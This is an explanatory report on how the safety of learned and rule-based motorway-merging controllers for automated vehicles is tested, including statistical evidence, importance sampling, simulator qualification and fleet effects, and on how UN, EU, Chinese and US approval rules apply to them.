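Counting crashes instead of deaths makes the test feasible, but a controller could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still kill more of the people involved.

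Fleets have grown since 2016. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo offered driverless taxis to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026. A fleet of 2,000 cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a company that runs such a fleet has already deployed its software, so the evidence comes too late to justify the first release.

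If a road authority accepts one crash per million merges, showing that a policy meets this target takes about three million merges without a crash. The target crash rate is about two and a half times lower than the earlier estimate for American drivers of one per 410,000 merges, which assumes that a tenth of crashes happen at merges. At one merge every 20 kilometres, the test would require 60 million kilometres, or about 20 months for Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars. The cars could finish in 104 days by repeatedly using the same ramp and merging every five minutes, but the test would then provide little evidence about other ramps.

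### What remains valid after a change

All these figures apply only if the controller stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind any reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Retraining can change every parameter in a neural network, so an update meant to prevent late merges might also alter how the car responds to a lorry in a traffic jam. Engineers can repeat old tests to check for known failures, but they cannot tell from the new parameters which other responses have changed.

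If developers retrained their policy every three months, the 100 cars would complete about 440,000 merges with each version. Even with no crashes, that would support a claim no stronger than one crash in 146,000 merges. The fleet could drive for decades without providing enough evidence that any version meets the one-in-a-million target.

A change to one parameter of a written rule is easier to check because engineers can calculate its effects before any car moves. Shortening the headway in IDM from 1.2 to 1.1 seconds reduces the equilibrium gap in the earlier example from 38.7 to 35.7 metres, and the longest safe reaction delay from 1.55 to 1.43 seconds.

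Small changes can still have large effects. With FHWA's constants, shortening the headway of ordinary cruise control from 1.6 to 1.5 seconds reduces the gap at 25 metres per second by 2.5 metres, but it takes the headway below the 1.52-second limit under which a line of cars amplifies slow changes in speed. It also leaves less room for cars merging from the ramp. Engineers would have to repeat the tests of platoons and busy merges, though they could use the equation to decide where to look for problems.

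*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give partial weight to evidence collected before a car's operating conditions changed. In its example, a car has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. Before seeing any test results, an assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in summer safety that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

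After 200 summer scenarios with no failures, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios with no failures raises this to about 89.9%, the same increase that roughly 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds little because the assessor is still unsure how the seasons compare.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining as a change that casts doubt on old evidence, but their example keeps the software fixed and they leave software updates to future work. An earlier paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), extends this kind of reasoning to new versions of a vehicle. The 90% is hard to justify for a retrained network because, while weather records can support the belief that summer is safer, no comparable evidence shows that the new network is no worse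 than the old one.

Prior confidence also matters when nothing has changed. Suppose a policy crashes either once in 10 million merges or once in 100,000. After 100,000 merges without a crash, an assessor who started 50% confident in the lower rate should be 73% confident, while one who started at 90% should be at 96%. Evidence about the design, such as a verified safety filter, can justify a higher starting confidence and so reduce the driving needed.

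### Testing chosen situations

Most motorway kilometres provide no evidence of how a car handles danger, so scenario-based testing skips them and puts the car directly into representative or dangerous situations. The international standard ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) covers how to choose such tests, and its criteria include how common, critical and complex a scenario is.

Liu and colleagues describe a test modelled on the human driving exam. The initial gap and the difference in speed define each case in which another car cuts in. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find realistic combinations, then graded each by how hard the car under test would have to brake. They left out cases that were trivial or physically impossible to survive. They ran each of the resulting 36 cases three times, and a single collision meant failing the test.

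*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed six of the 14 tests, including the cut-in test. It failed the other eight, including roundabout entry, the test closest to a ramp merge. In the roundabout test, 6.7% of cases ended in a collision.

Passing 36 cases is evidence about the untested ones only if a car that passes one case also passes similar ones. The researchers assumed this for cut-ins, but their own results cast doubt on it. In a longer simulation, Autoware sometimes froze in a roundabout, but only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. The assumption is more plausible for IDM, whose braking varies smoothly with the gap, than for a neural network or a rule with sharp thresholds such as MOBIL.

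A list of passed and failed scenarios also doesn't give a crash rate, because some scenarios are far more common than others. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous, which requires no data on how often each occurs. But a controller that is dangerous in a smaller share of scenarios could still crash more often if those scenarios are common.

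### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the real crash rate from tests that contain far more danger than real traffic. Each crash then counts for less, in proportion to how much the test exaggerated its likelihood:

$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\,I(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $x_i$ is everything the surrounding traffic does in test $i$, and $I$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. $P(x)$ is the probability of that traffic behavior on a real road, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test.

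Suppose a sudden cut-in occurs in one out of every 10,000 merges, and a policy crashes in 1% of merges with a cut-in and in no others. Its true crash rate is one per million merges. Researchers run 10,000 simulated merges and include a cut-in in half of them.

| | Merges with a cut-in | Other merges |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a crash | 0.0002 | 2 |
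| Crashes in 10,000 tests | 50 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Seeing 50 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic would take about 50 million merges.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the test gives every possible crash some chance of occurring, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the policy also crashes in one ordinary merge out of 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. Its true crash rate is then 11 in a million. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary merges, so there is a 95% chance that this fault never appears and the researchers still report about one in a million. In the other 5% of tests, a crash with a weight of 2 would push the estimate up to about 200 in a million. Over many repeated tests the estimates would average about 11 in a million, though almost no single test would report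 a figure close to that.

The real-world probabilities must also be right. If sudden cut-ins actually occur in one in 2,000 merges, the true rate is five times the estimate, and more tests will not reveal the error.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains another method, subset simulation, which calculates the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. For example, if 1% of merges have a time-to-collision below 3 seconds, 1% of those fall below 1 second, and 1% of those end in a crash, the crash rate is one in a million. Researchers can estimate each 1% from a few thousand runs, as long as they can restart the simulation from the dangerous moments.

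### Training traffic to cause crashes

An adversarial search looks for any behaviour by other vehicles, however unlikely, that makes the car crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. Its reward was 20 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. In one crash it found, three vehicles surrounded the car by cutting in, changing lanes and accelerating together.

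A search like this can expose faults, but it does not give a crash rate, because real drivers rarely work together to trap a car. The number of failures also means little if they are near-copies of one another, a problem that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* identifies in published evaluations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) takes a more realistic approach, using records of real crashes to guide the simulated vehicles.

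Feng and colleagues found that ordinary RL could not learn even the unrestricted search. Nearly all the training data came from moments when no crash was near, so the useful signal was lost. Their dense version deletes those moments and joins the critical ones. In the search with eight vehicles, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

They also used the dense method for importance sampling. Most simulated vehicles drive as recorded drivers do. At critical moments, a trained network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move. The network's reward penalises crashes with large weights, because a few of them make the estimate erratic. In the cut-in example, one crash in an ordinary merge counts as much as 10,000 crashes in merges with a cut-in.

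The table shows results for 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The researchers stopped when the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per drive, unweighted | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 310 |
| Drives needed | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the trained traffic gave the same crash rate as ordinary traffic, within the margin of error, but needed about 2,100 times fewer drives. For 25-kilometre trips, it needed about 940 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware on a highway test track with virtual traffic. This test needed about 156 drives, compared with an estimated 25 million in ordinary traffic.

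These savings would reduce the three million merges to a number feasible on a test track. However, the tests varied the traffic and road layout, but not the weather or radio messages. They also assumed the simulated drivers' normal behaviour was correct, so any error in it would carry over to the estimated crash rate.

Liu and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by making simulated drivers err as people do. A driver may briefly overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, for example, and the researchers adjust how often each error occurs until the simulated crashes resemble those in police records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The rates match closely partly because the researchers tuned the errors to crash statistics. The simulation is still much better than merge simulations in which one in ten human merges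 ends in a crash.

In about 3,500 laps of this simulated town, Autoware crashed an estimated once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Many crashes happened because it did not yield when it had the right of way, even though another driver clearly was not going to stop. The researchers gave it the exact positions of other vehicles, so its crash rate with real sensors could be higher.

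### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has some property in every situation within a defined set. For a rule with a few constants, the proof can be simple algebra. The string-stability condition for cruise control, for example, covers gentle speed changes of every frequency, which no finite number of tests could do.

Neural networks are harder to verify. One simple method divides the range of each input into intervals and calculates limits on the network's output for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, Nakka and colleagues' six inputs give a million combinations, and the 15 inputs in Yin and colleagues' policy give a million billion. Verification tools divide the ranges more efficiently, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of inputs. Limits on a single action also do not show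 that a sequence of actions ends in a safe merge.

Verifying a safety filter is often easier than verifying the network itself. Xu and colleagues' guarantee holds whatever the policy does, so it remains valid after retraining. Developers would therefore need to do much less re-testing for collision safety, but they would still have to check whether the retrained policy merges successfully and without long delays.

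A proof cannot show that its assumptions hold on the road. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (2024) describes a filter that lets a CAV protect the human-driven vehicles behind it. If its model of those drivers is inaccurate, the filter may fail to keep them safe. Proofs about a controller also do not cover faults in the surrounding software, such as the one in the direction check on Interstate 24.

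### Whether the simulator is credible

Most methods that reduce the amount of test driving rely instead on a simulator, which must itself be shown to be accurate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that accelerated methods typically require validated simulation models or detailed data.

ISO has published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*. The catalogue of Serbia's national standards institute gives its publication date as 7 October 2026, and Highways News reported it on 5 November in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard.

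The document sets criteria and procedures for judging how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. It covers open-loop tests, in which the driving software's decisions do not affect what happens next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. A merge needs closed-loop testing because the car behind may respond by braking or closing the gap. According to an ISO draft from March 2026, the scheme may extend to tests that combine simulation with real hardware or a whole vehicle.

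The document covers neither the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, nor the performance of the driving system itself. A qualified simulator could therefore still contain simulated human drivers who react instantly, unless someone validates the driver model separately. According to Highways News, the document can support an application for approval under new United Nations rules but does not replace their requirements.

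A useful check for a merging policy would compare simulated drivers with recorded ones on the behaviour that matters most: which gaps they accept, how soon they respond to a merging car and how often they refuse to make room. Developers could also run the same merges in simulation and on a track. Liu and colleagues report that their track tests produced a variety of crashes consistent with those in simulation, but they give no crash rate for the track, so the comparison is only rough.

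### A fleet that changes the traffic

Even a perfect simulation of today's traffic would not show whether a cooperative fleet is safe, because the fleet changes the traffic as it grows. At a penetration rate of 5%, a merging CAV almost always interacts with human drivers, but at 50% it often interacts with another CAV running the same policy.

Suppose a policy merges safely except when the cars ahead of and behind the gap are both CAVs, in which case it crashes once in 2,500 such merges. The table shows what happens as the CAV fleet grows, assuming CAVs are randomly distributed.

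| Penetration rate | Merges between two CAVs | Crashes per million merges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 4 |
| 20% | 4% | 16 |
| 50% | 25% | 100 |

The same policy meets the one-in-a-million target when CAVs make up 5% of traffic but misses it by a factor of 100 when they make up 50%. A test of three million merges at the 5% share would include only about 7,500 merges between two CAVs.

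Human drivers may also respond to the changing mix of vehicles. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that participants spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. The drop occurred because participants kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and spent more of their following time behind trucks (48%, up from 8%), not because they became more cautious in general.

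This effect may be due more to the trucks' size than to automation, and most of the participants were under 30. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people followed more closely after driving beside platoons with short gaps. A simulation that uses one fixed model of human driving would miss both effects.

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that the effect of automated vehicles depends on speed and on whether they cluster together, as well as on their share of traffic. A test at "50% penetration" could mean that CAVs and human-driven cars strictly alternate, so that no two CAVs are next to each other, or that all the CAVs drive in one long group, so that almost half of all neighbouring pairs consist of two CAVs.

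Testing a single car would not reveal problems that appear only when many automated vehicles drive in a line. *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) describes how a growing disturbance can make one partly automated car after another hand control back to its driver.

Studies of learned policies at intersections give mixed evidence on how performance changes with the penetration rate. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), the average reward was lowest at 40% CAVs, 37% worse than at the best penetration rate, but results at 40% varied so much that the dip could be due to chance. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports conflict rates of 15.7% to 23.6% at penetration rates of 40% to 50%, with more variation than at higher penetration rates.

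Other policies have coped better. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reports that a learned platooning strategy kept traffic stable at every penetration rate tested. Mu and colleagues trained their lane-changing policy with 17%, 25% and 33% CAVs, and it also outperformed the written rules at 12.5% and 50%, rates it had not trained on. However, the 100 test episodes at each rate provide almost no evidence about rare crashes.

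Before release, developers can run accelerated tests at penetration rates of 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with CAVs both clustered and spread out, and count merges between two CAVs separately. They can then expand the fleet in steps. In the example, going from 5% to 10% penetration raises the crash rate from one to four per million, which is bad but much less so than a jump to 100 per million. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

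Limiting the size of the national fleet would not be enough, because CAVs may concentrate around one depot or on one commuter route and make up 50% of traffic there long before they do elsewhere. Cars running different companies' policies may also meet at the same ramp, and a test with copies of a single policy would not cover that. Whenever one company retrained its policy, the other companies' cars would face different traffic, even if their own software had not changed.

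## What approval rules ask of a learned controller

The UN and EU rules require a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough, to let officials check that argument and watch some tests, and to keep reporting once the vehicle is in use. Regulators do not expect the manufacturer to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its first sale. Officials approve the whole automated driving system, so a merging policy is only one part of what they assess.

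### Which rules apply, and when

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for the first worldwide rules on driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation is for countries that write their own rules, such as the United States.

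Neither text is binding yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The US road safety agency's notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026), explains that each country will decide whether to adopt all or part of the global text, and that a country that cannot adopt it will give its reasons in writing.

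| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Safety yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | A competent and careful human driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | No more risk than a comparable vehicle with a driver |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Approved, takes effect on 1 July 2027 | A qualified and attentive human driver |
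| US federal requirements | NHTSA plans to seek comments | Not yet set |

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes the draft that contains the UN standard. China's standard covers Level 3 cars, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no human input in designated environments. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and must bring itself to the safest possible state if the driver doesn't respond. There is little time for this on a ramp. At 25 metres per second, a car that requests a takeover halfway along a 300-metre acceleration lane reaches the end in 6 seconds.

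The EU rules are the only ones in the table already in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. A driverless lorry could therefore use a motorway ramp on its approved route. Manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under the small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards removing that limit, but only for automated parking.

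### What a manufacturer has to show

The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft UN text sets no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

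Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is stricter than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which equals 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. An hourly target also favours slow vehicles, since halving the speed halves the hourly death rate if the rate per mile stays the same.

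The manufacturer must also show that the system adds no risk in any safety-relevant scenario. A policy that merges less safely than people do therefore cannot make up for it by following other cars more safely. If human drivers crash once in 410,000 merges, as estimated earlier, showing with 95% confidence that the policy crashes no more often would take about 1.2 million merges without a crash.

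The regulation does not require that kind of proof. Officials spot-check whether the safety argument is logical and the manufacturer's tests cover enough scenarios. They also audit the manufacturer's safety management, meaning its procedures for design, testing, fault tracking and updates, and issue a certificate valid for up to three years. If the evidence satisfies them, the law treats the remaining risk as acceptable, though the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life.

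Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they validate it against physical tests. This validation can include the model of how other road users interact, which the ISO simulation standard does not cover. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that officials must run or witness.

### The merging tests

The EU requires several tests that involve merging if the vehicle's approved conditions include it. The vehicle has to change lanes where its own lane ends, merge into an occupied lane, and react when another vehicle moves towards the same space. For motorway entry, officials test it with vehicles approaching from behind at different speeds, including a motorcycle or similar, and with a platoon alongside. The officials choose the speeds and distances, which makes it harder to train a policy for the exact test.

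The regulation sets no minimum number of runs. A short series of tests can expose a bad controller but can't show that a controller is as safe as a human driver.

Some limits are precise. When a vehicle turns into a road where others have priority, the approaching traffic should not have to slow down. If it does, the regulation assumes that its drivers react after 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than $\beta = 3$ metres per second squared. With a reaction time $\rho$ and a closing speed $\Delta v$, such a driver avoids a collision only if the time-to-collision is at least

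$$\rho + \frac{\Delta v}{2\beta}$$

At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, that is 2.3 seconds. The 6-metre cut-in that a policy could learn among IDM cars that react instantly leaves 1.2 seconds. Motorway entry uses separate lane-change limits from UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. Still, the example shows how a manoeuvre that earns full reward in simulation can fail an approval test.

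An automated vehicle on the main road must also avoid hitting some cars that cut in. If its passengers wear seat belts and the other car is travelling 20 kilometres per hour slower, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision at any time-to-collision above 0.71 seconds, which is a gap of about 4 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. It assumes that the automated vehicle starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds, far sooner than the automated cars responded in the road tests that Raju cites.

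The United States may rely more on fixed tests. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, describes plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. He wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Published tests would be easier to enforce than a safety case, but developers could train a policy on those exact scenarios and leave it weak in others. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

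### The same rules for both kinds of controller

The EU regulation of 2022 does not mention neural networks or reinforcement learning. Its only special provision for learned software requires manufacturers that use "continuous learning algorithms" to document how they process data. That phrase most naturally means software that keeps learning in use, but the merging policies described here stop learning before deployment.

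The same paperwork can still be much harder to complete for a learned controller. The manufacturer must list every input to the driving system, give its working range and describe how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. For IDM, the equation provides most of this description. Yin and colleagues' policy has 15 inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the other 14, so its developers could describe typical responses but probably not every one. The regulation does not specify how detailed the description must be, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same network.

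Hand-written controllers are also easier to adjust to meet a new limit. An engineer can lower MOBIL's braking limit for the car behind from 4 metres per second squared to 3 and repeat the tests, while a learned policy needs retraining or a filter. The advantage of a filter is that its rule can go straight into the safety case.

NHTSA's outline of the UN global text likewise lists requirements for the driving system and its manufacturer but has no separate heading for learned software. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a clarification of a "statement on use of artificial intelligence" among the drafting papers.

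### When the software changes

Retraining a merging policy is a software update, which the EU regulation handles mainly through identification and procedure. Approved software carries an identification number, and the manufacturer must follow UN Regulation No. 156 on managing updates. If a change alters what a component does under the approval rules, the component's identification must also change. Each crash or emergency record must include the software version that was running, so investigators can separate a retrained policy's record from its predecessor's.

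The regulation does not specify how much new testing an update needs, or distinguish between shortening a headway by a tenth of a second and replacing every parameter in a network. Where a manufacturer seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions, officials and the manufacturer should avoid duplicating tests where possible. Avoiding repeat tests is riskier for a retrained network than for a small change to a written rule. A May 2026 list of the UN drafters' future work, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, still includes "system updates and thresholds".

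### Radio links and cooperation

The EU regulation allows a vehicle to depend on outside equipment but does not require V2X. Manufacturers must list any off-board systems the vehicle needs and analyse what happens if it loses its connection. Officials must include connectivity problems among the critical scenarios they check. The 2026 rules for automated parking also require any outside information the vehicle relies on to be available, compatible and secure.

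A manufacturer has good reason to keep the V2X link optional. If the vehicle's approval required a working link for automated driving, the vehicle would have to stop in the safest possible place if it lost the link. On a ramp, it might then have to join fast traffic from a standstill. A controller that can fall back on the vehicle's own sensors, as CACC can, avoids the need to stop, provided the manufacturer can show that the fallback is safe.

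The regulation covers cooperation only briefly. Tests must confirm "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour", such as when merging in dense traffic, but the regulation does not specify how to measure what is reasonable. It has no rules for how two vehicles agree on who goes first, share a planned path or respond when one of them breaks the agreement. Its preamble leaves out a common data format for platoons of different makes because standardisation was unfinished. A company could therefore gain approval for a vehicle that negotiates its merges, but would itself have to supply most of the safety criteria for the negotiation.

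### Effects on other traffic

Under the EU rules, an automated vehicle must avoid disruptions to traffic flow, such as those caused by stopping too often in its lane. The regulation sets no target for throughput, delay or merge success. A policy therefore gains no credit for raising a road's capacity by 10%, and would probably still pass if it slowed the main road slightly.

The UN text contains a similar ban on unreasonable disruption. Britain proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), clarifying that ordinary use of an on-ramp is allowed even when other drivers must adjust their speed. Without guidance like this, a cautious manufacturer might build a car that waits on the ramp for a perfect gap. Officials would still have to decide how much slowing is too much.

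The EU tests examine one automated vehicle at a time, so they would miss the fleet effects described earlier. The cap of 1,500 registrations does not stop an operator from putting most of those vehicles on one route.

### Testing that continues after approval

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how automated vehicles behave. Regulators limit where a vehicle may drive, test its overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms inside it, and keep assessing it after sale. In Eriksson's view, this erases the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

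The regulation strongly supports this argument. A manufacturer may replace the standard scenario values with its own if it can justify them, and data from vehicles in service must then support its choice. Part of the evidence for the approved design therefore becomes available only after the vehicles are in use on public roads.

Regulators argue that some risks show up only in use. UN News (2026) explains that monitoring and reporting let authorities assess real-world performance after deployment. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), also regards the new rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology. Regulators would have to wait decades for certainty, because demonstrating the EU's indicative target would take 30 million hours.

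Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles in the United States and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. The case partly supports both sides, since driving on public roads revealed the fault and led to a response, but only after the public had been exposed to it.

How well monitoring protects people depends on how quickly it detects a problem. Suppose 1,500 vehicles each run eight hours a day, or about 4.4 million hours a year in total. At the EU's indicative rate, they would cause a death roughly every two years, and confirming that rate would take nearly seven years without a death. Officials would notice a system ten times as dangerous, but only after it had caused about four deaths in its first year.

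Under the EU rules, manufacturers therefore have to report more than deaths. They must notify authorities without delay of any crash in which someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or damage exceeds a threshold. They have a month to report certain other failures, such as driving outside the approved conditions, and each year they must show that performance still matches the assessment made before sale.

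These records have gaps on merging. The vehicle must log every abandoned lane change, but it need not log a successful one unless an emergency, a collision or an abandoned attempt follows within 30 seconds. An authority could therefore count failed merges without knowing how many were attempted. If a CAV forces its way in and the driver behind brakes and is hit by a third car, the CAV's log may show an uneventful merge.
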